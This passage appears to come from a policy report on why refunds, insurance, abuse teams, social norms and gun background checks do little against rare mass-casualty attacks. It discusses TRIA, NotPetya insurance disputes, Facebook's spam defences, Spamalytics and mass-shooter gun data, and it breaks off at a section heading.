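Institutions can compensate for deaths but cannot reverse them, and removing the attacker's gain achieves nothing if the attacker did not want money. Florêncio and Herley argue that stealing bank passwords is a bad business because getting the money out is so difficult. They consider it good news that hackers have moved from vandalism to theft, since "getting in and getting out with money" is much harder than breaking things. A vandal needs no money mule, so the shortage of mules that limits theft does not hold him back. A mass shooter has already got what he wanted by the time any institution could respond. The threat of losing the proceeds could still deter someone who attacks a power grid for ransom, so whether this defence works depends on the attacker's motive as well as the scale of the harm.

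Banks may also fail to notice attackers while they prepare, because reversal starts when an account holder disowns a payment. A person who buys weapons or chemicals with his own card won't disown the purchase, and there is no victim yet to complain. Even the freeze that saved the Oregon city's $6 million followed an earlier victim's report about the same account. The identity checks that make false accounts hard to open do not depend on a complaint or on the size of the loss, so they could help investigators trace a plotter's purchases. But they only establish who a customer is, and most people who plan an attack could pass them under their own names.

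## Insuring the loss, and where insurance stops

Insurance can pay for a loss that nobody can reverse. An insurer that replaces a burgled family's television spreads the cost over thousands of households that paid premiums and were not burgled. It can keep doing so as long as it can roughly predict its total payouts.

In *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, a report for the US Congress, Webel (2022) takes four conditions for an insurable risk from a standard textbook: enough people must buy cover for losses to be reasonably predictable; each loss must be definite and measurable; each loss must be accidental; and losses must be unlikely to strike a large share of policyholders at the same time. Burglary meets these conditions closely enough to be insurable. The burglar acts on purpose, but the loss is accidental from the household's point of view, and burglaries are common enough that last year's claims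 are a good guide to next year's.

Those claims also let the insurer charge according to risk. A household that makes frequent claims pays more, a practice called experience rating. Insured people may take less care (economists call this moral hazard), so the insurer usually makes them pay the first part of any loss, the deductible. It may also require a proper lock or offer a discount for an alarm.

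### Why pooling fails when everyone is hit at once

Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 loss in a year. On average 100 will claim, and the insurer will pay out $1 million. It charges each household $130, collecting $1.3 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will be between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20, and the premiums will not cover the claims in less than one year in 500. Claims are more predictable in a bigger pool. With a million households, the typical variation is about 1 per cent of the average, compared with 10 per cent for the smaller pool.

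Now suppose the households all live below the same dam. Each still has a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 loss, but if the dam fails, they all suffer the loss at once.

| | Independent losses | One dam |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Claims in a typical year | $0.8–1.2 million | $0 |
| Claims in a once-in-a-century year | about $1.2 million | $100 million |

The insurer would need about 77 years of premiums to pay for the dam's failure, and the dam might fail in the first year. Signing up more households in the valley only makes the bill larger. Insurers deal with this partly by selling in many valleys and partly by buying cover from reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. A reinsurer can spread its risk across, for example, a dam in one country and an earthquake in another. This works if the disasters are independent and somebody can estimate how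 likely they are. When losses are heavy-tailed, even a long and accurate record may give a poor estimate.

### Terrorism cover after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and reinsurers bore about two-thirds of that. Reinsurers had no public data or models to price the next attack, so within months they largely stopped covering terrorism. Primary insurers, which sell to the public, then tried to stop too. Most needed permission from state regulators, and by early 2002, Webel reports, 45 states had approved standard wording that excluded terrorism from commercial policies.

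Webel doubts that terrorism meets the textbook's conditions. Its losses have been unpredictable, and attackers choose their targets and keep changing their methods. Insurers can keep too many policyholders from being hit at once by selling less cover in likely target areas, but that makes cover hardest to find where people most want it.

Lenders often require insurance on the buildings they finance, and Congress feared that construction would stall. In November 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover. In return, the federal government shares their losses without charging them a premium.

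The government shares insurers' losses only after a large attack. The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as terrorism, which requires insured losses of more than $5 million, and certified losses across the industry must exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government pays 80 per cent of its remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $500 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $300 million, or $260 million in total. The government would pay the remaining $240 million.

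The Treasury would normally get this money back. If insured losses from an attack are below about $53.3 billion (the 2025 threshold), it must recover 140 per cent of its outlay, or $336 million in this example, through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. In effect, the government lends the industry money so that it can spread the losses over several years. Above the threshold, the compulsory recovery shrinks and eventually disappears, so taxpayers may bear more of the cost. Once insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers have to pay anything further.

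All these thresholds apply to insured losses. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed three people and injured hundreds, but Webel notes that insured losses in the covered lines did not reach $5 million, so it could not qualify for certification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), the Treasury had never certified an attack by June 2026, and the programme had paid out nothing.

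TRIA gives the least help with the weapons likely to cause the largest losses. Congress neither included nor excluded nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. But the government shares only losses that insurers have to pay, and most commercial policies contain exclusions that would probably apply to such an attack. No court has tested those exclusions after a terrorist attack. The main exception is workers' compensation, which state law requires to cover injuries at work whatever their cause. The Treasury found that insurers have recently been offering somewhat more cover for these attacks, though probably much less in big cities. The insurance market Lloyd's of London told the Treasury that the problem was "beyond the capacity of the private market to solve".

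Congress meant the programme to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built the capacity to cover terrorism on their own. It has renewed the programme four times, and the Congressional Research Service sees little progress towards a private replacement. The current law expires at the end of 2027. The ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 for a renewal that would also raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029. On 28 September the Senate passed its own extension to 2034. Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026) reports that the two bills differ, so the chambers still have to agree on one text.

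The programme lapsed once, for 12 days around New Year 2015. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, says that exclusions insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically and removed cover without notice. This account comes from supporters of renewal with a bill to promote, but it fits what insurers did in 2002.

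Some withdrawals are temporary. After the American riots of the late 1960s, insurers left the affected cities and Congress set up a similar reinsurance scheme, which it closed in 1985 once private reinsurers had returned. Terrorism losses are harder to cover from premiums. The Treasury estimates that insurers, not counting those that companies set up to cover themselves, earned $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. If insurers had spent none of that money, it would pay for roughly one attack on the scale of September 2001.

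### Nuclear accidents and the NotPetya cyberattack

Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. A serious accident might cost far more, and companies were unwilling to build without more cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool funded by the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement to 2065.

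The American pool has never faced a severe test. Insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the worst at an American commercial reactor. Compensation for the Fukushima accident of 2011 in Japan has passed ten trillion yen, several times what the American pool could pay.

Insurers had already sold the policies when the NotPetya attack exposed them to an extreme loss. In June 2017 the malicious software spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and destroyed data on their computers. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several of its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for loss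 from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, over a claim of about $100 million.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeal court agreed in May 2023. The judges held that the exclusion covered military action, not a cyberattack on an accounting program's customers. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could decide. Mondelez had settled with Zurich in 2022. Lloyd's had told its insurers to exclude, from the end of March 2023, state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. NotPetya's victims received substantial compensation, partly because the insurers had not foreseen such an attack when they wrote the contracts. The new wording may leave victims of the next such attack without cover.

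The Treasury makes the same distinction for cyber insurance as a whole. Insurers adapted to frequent ransomware attacks within a few years, but many of their policies might not cover a catastrophic attack. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute that campaigns on national security, argues that private reinsurers cannot fill this gap in coverage and that the government should set up a separate programme for cyber losses.

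### Exclusions and new policies for AI

Insurers have begun to treat AI in the same way. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted wording that would exclude claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI from several kinds of liability policy. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could bear a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

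Thousands of businesses rely on a handful of AI models, so a fault in one model could bring claims from all the businesses that use it in the same week. The Treasury lists the growing use of AI tools among the possible causes of a catastrophic cyber loss.

Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's that pays when a customer's AI tool does markedly worse than it did in testing, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. These products mostly cover failures that a business can measure and that cost it a limited sum. They might make buyers more careful with chatbots, but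 they are not designed to pay for a mass-casualty attack by someone who had help from an AI system.

### Whether insurers prevent harm

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can often control risk better than government agencies. An insurer pays when harm occurs, so it has a reason to find out what causes the harm, and its claims files contain data that officials may lack. It can reward precautions with lower premiums, inspect its customers and refuse to cover the riskiest. American boiler insurers, for example, have inspected boilers since the 1860s.

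Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, reply that insurers do this less often, and less well, than the theory predicts. An insurer that can charge a dangerous customer more need not make that customer safer. Research into prevention is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. Customers who resent strict conditions can also move to an insurer with looser ones.

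The cyber insurance market offers mixed evidence on whether insurers improve their customers' security. After ransomware attacks surged in 2019, insurers raised prices, examined applicants more strictly and narrowed their cover, and by 2022 they were paying out a smaller share of premiums in claims. The stricter examination may have pushed some companies to improve their security. But higher prices and narrower cover would have lowered that share even if no company had done so, and the Treasury reports that ordinary incidents have kept increasing.

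Terrorism insurance looks much more like Abraham and Schwarcz's account. The Congressional Research Service finds that insurers provide 30 to 35 per cent of terrorism cover without a specific charge, and the Treasury estimates that terrorism premiums have been only 1 to 2 per cent of all premiums in the covered lines. A landlord who installs barriers can therefore save little on the premium. The federal backstop weakens the incentive further, because it charges nothing in advance and any later surcharge would fall on careful and careless policyholders alike.

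Nuclear power is the better precedent for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument. Because every operator may have to pay for an accident at any other operator's plant, each has a stake in the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators created a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer considers that body's ratings when setting premiums. Government inspectors also supervise every plant, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record comes from insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar arrangement for developers of the most capable AI models, with limited but strict liability and compulsory insurance. Like Price-Anderson, it would apply to a few identifiable companies, and it could give them a reason to make their systems harder to misuse.

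Compulsory insurance partly addresses a problem that the economist Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The threat of having to pay for harm deters people only up to the value of what they own. For example, a company worth $1 billion might sell a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. If it looks only at its own finances, it will not pay $20 million for a precaution that would remove the whole risk. If the law requires it to insure for the full amount, the premium should make it bear the other $490 million of expected harm, provided an insurer is willing to sell such a policy.

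Most mass shooters could not pay for a fraction of the harm they do, and someone who expects to die in the attack has no reason to care about owing damages. Compulsory insurance would not help either, because insurers do not cover harm that a policyholder inflicts on purpose, and a person planning a massacre would ignore the requirement anyway. Insurers can influence such an attacker only through others, such as the owner of the targeted building or the company that supplied the means of attack. The supplier has a financial reason to be careful only where a court might hold it liable for what its customer did.

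## Learning from repeated abuse

Online platforms employ specialists, known as abuse teams, who learn from past abuse how to block new attempts. AI developers now have abuse teams too.

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Stein, Chen and Mangla described how they and their colleagues did this work at Facebook, where software checked 25 billion user actions a day for signs of abuse. A team of 30 oversaw the software, according to The Next Web's *Facebook's cyber security system checks 650,000 actions every second*. Facebook claimed that spam made up less than 4 per cent of messages and affected fewer than 0.5 per cent of users. Nobody outside the company checked those figures, but they suggest how few people can contain an enormous volume of petty abuse.

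### From a complaint to a filter

Suppose a scammer takes over somebody's account and sends her friends a link to a fake login page. Some friends mark the message as spam and others delete it. Either response gives the abuse team a labelled example, meaning a message together with a human verdict on it. The team uses these examples to write a rule, perhaps one that blocks any message with that link, or to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a new message is to be abusive. The platform then blocks messages that the rule or classifier flags, or disables the accounts that send them. Eventually the scammer notices that nobody is clicking and rewrites the message, and the team starts again with new complaints.

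Stein and colleagues describe a phishing attack on Facebook. The phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts, and Facebook filtered the messages by their wording. The phishers then broke up the words with punctuation, hidden formatting and images. Facebook responded by looking at users' spam reports, the internet addresses the messages came from and the methods used to disguise the words. To get round this, the phishers needed networks of hijacked computers in many places, which took far more resources than rewriting a subject line. That attack died out, though similar ones continued.

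The engineers divide this cycle into four phases. The attacker has the advantage in the first two, before anyone notices the attack and while the team prepares a response. The defender has the advantage in the last two, once the filter works and the attacker has to discover it and then find a way round it. An abuse team therefore tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. Facebook sometimes hid a suspected phisher's messages from everyone except him, so that he would take longer to realise he had been caught.

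Speed often matters more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather have a filter with a 2 per cent false-positive rate today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, than one with a 1 per cent rate tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000.

Attackers sometimes switch to methods that a platform cannot stop on its own. Facebook's *My first year fighting spam* (2012) describes a scam in which users unwittingly ran malicious code in their own browsers. Facebook's site had no flaw to fix, so its staff talked to browser makers, who added protections. The spammers then got round some of those protections by asking people to open the browser's JavaScript console, a tool meant for programmers.

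### What the loop needs

An abuse team can learn this way only if it sees a lot of abuse. A single phishing campaign on Facebook could send thousands of messages an hour, so it produced more examples in an afternoon than there have been chemical and biological terrorist attacks in decades.

The labels also have to arrive quickly. Someone who receives a phishing message can recognise it in seconds and report it with a button. When someone buys chemicals for a bomb, no victim receives anything to report, and the purchase may look the same as a farmer's. Investigators may learn its purpose only after the explosion, too late for the label to help stop that attack.

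To learn from past attacks, defenders also need new ones to resemble them. A scammer sends thousands of nearly identical messages because only a few people will fall for any one of them, so a filter built on the first hundred can catch the rest. Someone planning a single attack makes no copies. His preparations may resemble those of earlier attackers, but investigators have few earlier cases to compare them with, and he can read about those cases as easily as they can.

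Finally, the early misses must do little lasting harm. In a phishing attack that Stein and colleagues describe, Facebook detected the campaign in its eighth hour, after the phishers had stolen accounts and used them to steal more, but it could return those accounts to their owners. Its engineers even let some abuse through deliberately to measure how well a filter worked. They switched off the filter's response for a small group of users and compared that group with everyone else. A police force could not let bombers through to test its methods. It can stage mock attacks instead, but these test its defences only against attacks that the people staging them have thought of.

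The last condition is the hardest to do without. Governments do learn from mass-casualty attacks, and a bombing in one country can lead to better precautions in others, but only after the first successful attack has harmed people.

### Records that make repetition costly

Unlike a filter, which examines each act, a reputation system keeps a record of whoever carried it out. One of the simplest is the blocklist, a list of internet addresses that have sent spam. Operators set up email accounts that nobody uses, wait for spam to arrive and list the addresses it came from. Mail servers can then refuse anything from those addresses.

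For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of computers that criminals had infected and used to send spam (a botnet). Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on one widely used blocklist. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and the rest typically appeared within an hour and a half. After a computer was listed, most of the mail systems that Storm targeted accepted a smaller share of its messages, although some seemed to have no effective defence.

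Blocklists make an address less useful the more spam it sends. How much this hinders spammers depends on how hard it is to get another address. Blocklists are one reason spammers built botnets, since an ordinary home computer has no record of sending spam. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the Storm botnet could infect between 3,500 and 8,500 new computers a day.

On a social network, the record of past behaviour is tied to an account. Suppose a fake account costs a spammer $1 to set up and earns 20 cents a day. The spammer needs five days to break even. If the platform usually deletes such accounts on the third day, he loses 40 cents on each. Every account still does some harm, but he has no financial reason to open more. Stolen accounts are worth more to attackers because they come with real friends and a history, and Stein and colleagues found that attackers used them more carefully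 than fake ones. Facebook also kept a record of the people who reported abuse, because attackers could file false complaints.

Payment cards work similarly. A bank cancels a card number once its holder reports a theft, so a thief who has tested the card on a small purchase may lose the chance to make a large one. Shops also have records to protect. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods from shops advertised by spam, and most of the shops sent them. The paper notes that a shop that took the money and sent nothing would face disputed charges, which would endanger its ability to accept cards. Even a business that depends on illegal advertising may therefore treat its customers fairly honestly so that it can keep accepting cards.

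A person who intends to act only once does not care what happens to his account afterwards, and if he is new to the platform, it has no record against him. Platforms can restrict newcomers, for example by limiting how many messages they may send in their first week, but this inconveniences honest newcomers and a patient attacker can wait. An attacker with a long, blameless record is in an even better position, since the record counts in his favour until he acts. The threat of losing it means little to someone who expects to die or go to prison.

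### Taking the profit out of spam

Spammers repeat themselves because each message earns almost nothing. To find out how little, Kanich and colleagues altered some of the instructions passing through Storm so that some of its spam linked to their own copies of the advertised sites. On one, a copy of an online pharmacy, visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error page when they tried to check out, so nobody paid. The researchers counted each attempted checkout as a sale.

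| Stage of the pharmacy campaign (26 days) | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |
| Revenue if all 28 had paid | $2,731.88 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages, and about $8 in revenue per million. Commercial spam services reportedly charged almost $80 per million at the time, so a spammer who hired one would have lost a lot of money. Yet the campaign continued. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, partly because the address lists for this campaign matched those they used to recruit new computers. They could then send spam for little more than the wages of a few programmers. The study covered about 1.5 per cent of the botnet. Across the whole botnet, revenue would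 be around $3.5 million a year if the campaign ran continuously, with perhaps half going to the pharmacy.

These estimates rest on 28 attempted purchases in one campaign, and the researchers warn against applying their rates to other spam. But if margins were this thin, defenders did not have to stop every message to threaten the spammers' profits. A better filter that cut sales from 28 to 14 would have halved the spammers' income without reducing their costs.

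Levchenko and colleagues looked for where defenders could most damage that income. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the companies behind the advertised shops and made more than 100 purchases of drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. A spammer needs a domain name, a computer to host the shop, a supplier and a bank that will accept card payments. Domain names cost under $1 each in bulk and hosting as little as $30 a month, so spammers could cheaply replace either. Banks were much scarcer, and the 76 purchases with usable payment records went through only 13 of them. Three banks handled payment for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

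Finding a new bank took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide an account in less than five days. When they repeated some purchases over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but nearly always to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. Money mules are similarly scarce in payment fraud.

The paper proposes that American banks refuse card payments for certain goods when the seller's bank is on a list. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases faster than sellers could find new banks. The researchers expected political resistance, though card companies had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

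Pressure on profits works against a spammer because he cares about the average return. Once a million messages earn less than they cost to send, he stops, even if some would still get through. A person who wants to kill strangers for a cause has no income to compare with the cost. If defenders stop 99 such people, those failures do not make success worth any less to the hundredth. Cutting off an attacker's money can still delay him or force him to choose a cheaper weapon, but he needs only enough for one attack, while a spammer needs continuing profits.

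### Norms and the one person who ignores them

Communities also restrain abuse through norms, without any filter or formal record. A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, which people enforce by showing disapproval and, if that fails, by excluding the offender. If a researcher fakes results, colleagues may stop inviting him to conferences and then stop working with him. The sanction works if others find out what he did and he wants to remain part of the group.

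Stein and colleagues distinguish criminals from ordinary Facebook users who annoy others, for example by sending friend requests to strangers. Facebook explained to these users how others saw their behaviour, and its engineers report that this substantially reduced unwanted requests. It sometimes encouraged quarrelling friends to settle the matter between themselves. It did not try to persuade phishers, but locked them out of the accounts they had stolen.

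If 99 per cent of a forum's members are polite, the other 1 per cent can spoil only a few conversations. The same rate of good behaviour gives much less protection against an act that does its full damage if a single person carries it out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is a problem even among people who mean well. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done so and did not, but his decision was enough to give Australia a lasting plague of rabbits.

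"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a model in which several people each estimate whether an act would do more good than harm, and each goes ahead if the estimate is positive. They all want the best for the group, but their estimates contain independent random errors. Suppose the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the act for a good one. The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − 0.84^N, which has the same form as the earlier formula for at least one successful attack. It is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with 20. This effect is called the unilateralist's curse.

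Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. Each person might discuss the decision with the others, or act only if they think the benefit is large. In one version of the model, four people do best if each acts only when they estimate the value to be above 1. In the example above, that would cut the chance of a harmful act from 50 to about 9 per cent.

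*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle against acting alone. The objection is serious when people disagree about an act's value, as they do about publishing a scientific secret, because such a rule would also have prevented some good acts. It is much weaker against a norm that forbids mass killing, since almost nobody thinks society would lose anything if everyone obeyed.

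But the remedy is also much weaker there. The people in the model are trying to do good and would hold back if they saw that they might be wrong. Someone who wants many deaths is not making that mistake, so advice to defer to other people's judgement gives him no reason to stop. Suppose a million people have the means to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is 63 per cent. If stronger social disapproval halved each person's chance, it would fall to 39 per cent. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but even a norm that all but one person in a million obeyed would not be enough.

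### Whether practice helps in an emergency

Defenders of the everyday institutions can accept much of this and still argue that frequent minor cases keep staff in practice. Abuse teams also acquire fast tools and contacts at other companies, which they would need in an emergency. A government could not easily assemble such a team on the day of an attack.

Facebook's experience provides some evidence for this. Its engineers once had to write new code and send it to thousands of machines whenever they wanted a filter to check a new feature of a message. Constant attacks made this delay harmful, so they built a simple language in which staff could write a new rule and put it into use without restarting anything. They also pooled information from chat, messages and friend requests, because attackers moved between them. Neither tool depends on knowing the next attack in advance, and Stein and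 colleagues treat new attacks as "a part of normal operation". Contacts at other organisations can also help with attacks nobody predicted. Facebook's staff could report the browser scam to the companies whose software was involved, and the FBI could ask banks for the freeze that later saved the Oregon city's money.

These examples involve fraud and spam, and the Oregon theft was larger than the one before it but no different in kind. They support the reply best for attacks that spread over hours through systems the team already watches. If malicious software is moving from company to company, for example, staff who detect it in the eighth hour may save most of the potential victims. Cyber defenders also get frequent practice, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found procedures for responding to cyberattacks fairly mature. Detection in the eighth hour would not help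 the victims of a gunman who opens fire in a crowd.

Practice can also train people to look in the wrong place. Stein and colleagues warn that perfecting the filter for one attack leaves an abuse team less time for the others. It makes sense to start with whatever affects the most users. A person who quietly asks for help with a weapon affects nobody yet and prompts no complaints, so he would come last. Managers can assign staff to look for rare and dangerous users regardless of complaints, but those staff will see few real cases.

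## Background checks and mass shooters who bought their guns legally

Most American mass shooters whose guns researchers could trace had bought at least some of them legally, even though background checks ought to be more useful against mass-casualty attacks than refunds or insurance. An abuse team learns from new complaints, but a background check uses existing records, so a gun dealer can turn a customer away before anyone has complained about him. The check also works the same way whether the harm he intends is small or irreversible.

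### How the federal check works

Anyone who sells guns as a business needs a federal licence, and since November 1998 licensed dealers have had to check buyers through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs. The buyer shows photo identification and fills in a form that asks whether any legal bar applies. A false answer is a crime. The dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI or, in some states, to a state agency.

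A background check searches three databases. The Interstate Identification Index holds criminal histories, and the National Crime Information Center lists wanted people and protection orders. The NICS Indices list people the law bars from having guns for reasons that may not appear in a criminal history, such as commitment to a psychiatric hospital.

Federal law bars people from buying a gun if they have been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, whatever their actual sentence, or are under indictment for one. It also bars fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a psychiatric hospital, people dishonourably discharged from the military and some immigrants. A domestic violence conviction disqualifies a buyer even if the offence was minor, as do certain restraining orders. A conviction for a minor assault on a stranger usually does not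 disqualify a buyer, and neither does a diagnosis of depression or a habit of threatening colleagues.

Most answers arrive within minutes. If a record is unclear, such as an arrest with no outcome, the FBI delays the sale while an examiner contacts the police or the court. If the dealer has heard nothing after three business days, federal law allows the sale, though the dealer may still refuse and some states impose a longer wait. Since 2022 the FBI has had up to ten business days when the buyer is under 21 and may have a disqualifying juvenile record.

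In 2021, the latest year with a national count of refusals, the FBI and state and local agencies received about 22.4 million applications to buy guns or obtain permits and refused about 371,000 (1.7 per cent), according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025). Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* reports that the FBI's system processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from a record 39.3 million in 2020. That total includes checks on people who apply for, or already hold, permits to carry a concealed gun, according to the trade publication SGB Media, so it is not a count of guns sold. Without these checks, the total for December 2025 falls from 2.2 million to 1.6 million.

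Hardly any of these buyers intend a massacre. The worst year in the record of mass shooters discussed below had nine public mass shootings. If nine future attackers had applied in 2021, they would have made up about one in 2.5 million applications and, if all nine had been refused, one in 41,000 refusals. The federal check isn't designed to identify them. It bars whole categories of people whom legislators consider too risky to arm, even though most of those people would never have shot anyone.

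A refused buyer may also be able to avoid the check by buying from an unlicensed seller, such as a stranger they meet online. *Twelve Years of Mass Shootings in the United States*, by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, counts 29 states in which this is possible.

### How mass shooters got their guns

The Violence Project, a research group led by Jillian Peterson and James Densley, built a database of American mass shooters from news reports, social media and other open sources. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, supported the work with a grant and summarised the results in *Public Mass Shootings* (2022). The database covers 172 people who carried out 167 public mass shootings between 1966 and 2019, each of which killed at least four people.

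How the shooters got their guns is unconfirmed in 32.5 per cent of cases. Among the rest, 77 per cent of shooters bought at least some of their guns legally, and 13 per cent made illegal purchases. The share of all 172 shooters who bought at least one gun legally is therefore between about 52 per cent, if none of the shooters in the unconfirmed cases did, and about 84 per cent, if all of them did.

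The magazine Mother Jones (2012) found a similar pattern in 62 mass shootings between 1982 and 2012, in which the killers had obtained more than three quarters of their 143 guns legally. This is weak confirmation, because the two lists cover many of the same shootings.

In attacks on primary and secondary schools, by contrast, more than 80 per cent of the shooters stole guns from family members, though this percentage is rough because only about 13 of the shootings took place at such schools. The reason is that most pupils are too young to buy a gun from a dealer, and a background check on a parent who buys one does not assess the child who takes it years later.

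Nearly two thirds of the 172 shooters had a criminal record. Many of them could still buy guns legally, because most minor offences do not disqualify a buyer.

### Charleston and Sutherland Springs

Two of the best-known cases were failures to apply the existing rules. In April 2015 Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol from a dealer in South Carolina. His record showed a recent drug arrest, so the FBI delayed the sale. Police in Columbia had a report in which he admitted possessing the drug, and that admission would have barred him from buying the gun. But the arrest record named the wrong agency, and the FBI's examiner contacted the police in West Columbia, a different city. Three business days passed without an answer, and the dealer sold him the gun. Two months later he killed nine people at a church in Charleston. James Comey, then the FBI's director, said publicly that Roof should not have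 been able to buy it.

An Air Force court-martial convicted Devin Kelley in 2012 of assaulting his wife and her young son, which barred him from having guns. The Air Force did not send the FBI his fingerprints or the outcome of the trial, so he passed checks at licensed dealers and bought several guns. In November 2017 he killed 26 people, counting an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas.

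In 2021 a federal judge held the government 60 per cent responsible for the deaths and injuries at Sutherland Springs, finding that Kelley would more likely than not have been deterred if the Air Force had reported his conviction. The finding is counterfactual and concerns only one man. Texas also did not require checks on private sales, so he might have bought a gun that way. Still, the judge concluded after a trial, and with reasons, that a gun shop's refusal can stop a mass shooter.

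Better record-keeping can correct such failures, and in 2018 Congress passed a law to push federal agencies to send the FBI the records they hold. The law does not affect buyers who had no disqualifying record.

### Why the database cannot show that checks fail

Critics of gun laws often cite the 77 per cent figure as proof that background checks do not work, but it cannot prove this because a list of successful attackers leaves out everyone whom a check stopped. *Is there evidence background checks deter mass shootings?*, a fact-check by Hutton, gives the critics some support. It reports that most mass shooters acquired guns despite background checks. It also reports that RAND, a research organisation, found the evidence that checks prevent mass shootings inconclusive, which is not the same as finding that checks fail.

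Suppose 200 people want to carry out a mass shooting and each goes to a gun shop. Of these, 120 have no disqualifying record and buy a gun legally. A background check blocks the other 80, who must either get a gun illegally or give up.

| Refused buyers who give up | Attacks that follow | Share of attackers who bought legally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60% |
| 50 | 150 | 80% |
| All 80 | 120 | 100% |

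The share of attackers with legal guns is highest where the check prevents the most attacks, because the check stops people who could not buy legally. Ranking the three outcomes by the last column alone could therefore put them in the wrong order. The real figure of 77 per cent could come from a check that stopped many attackers, or from one that stopped none in a population where few had disqualifying records.

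Refusal data do not settle whether background checks prevent mass shootings. Almost none of the 371,000 applicants refused in 2021 would have become mass shooters, and nobody can identify the few who might have. People who expect to fail a check may also never apply, so they do not appear in the data.

The database supports the narrower conclusion that perfect enforcement of the current rules would not have prevented most of the legal purchases it records, because the buyers were legally allowed to buy guns.

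### Comparing states

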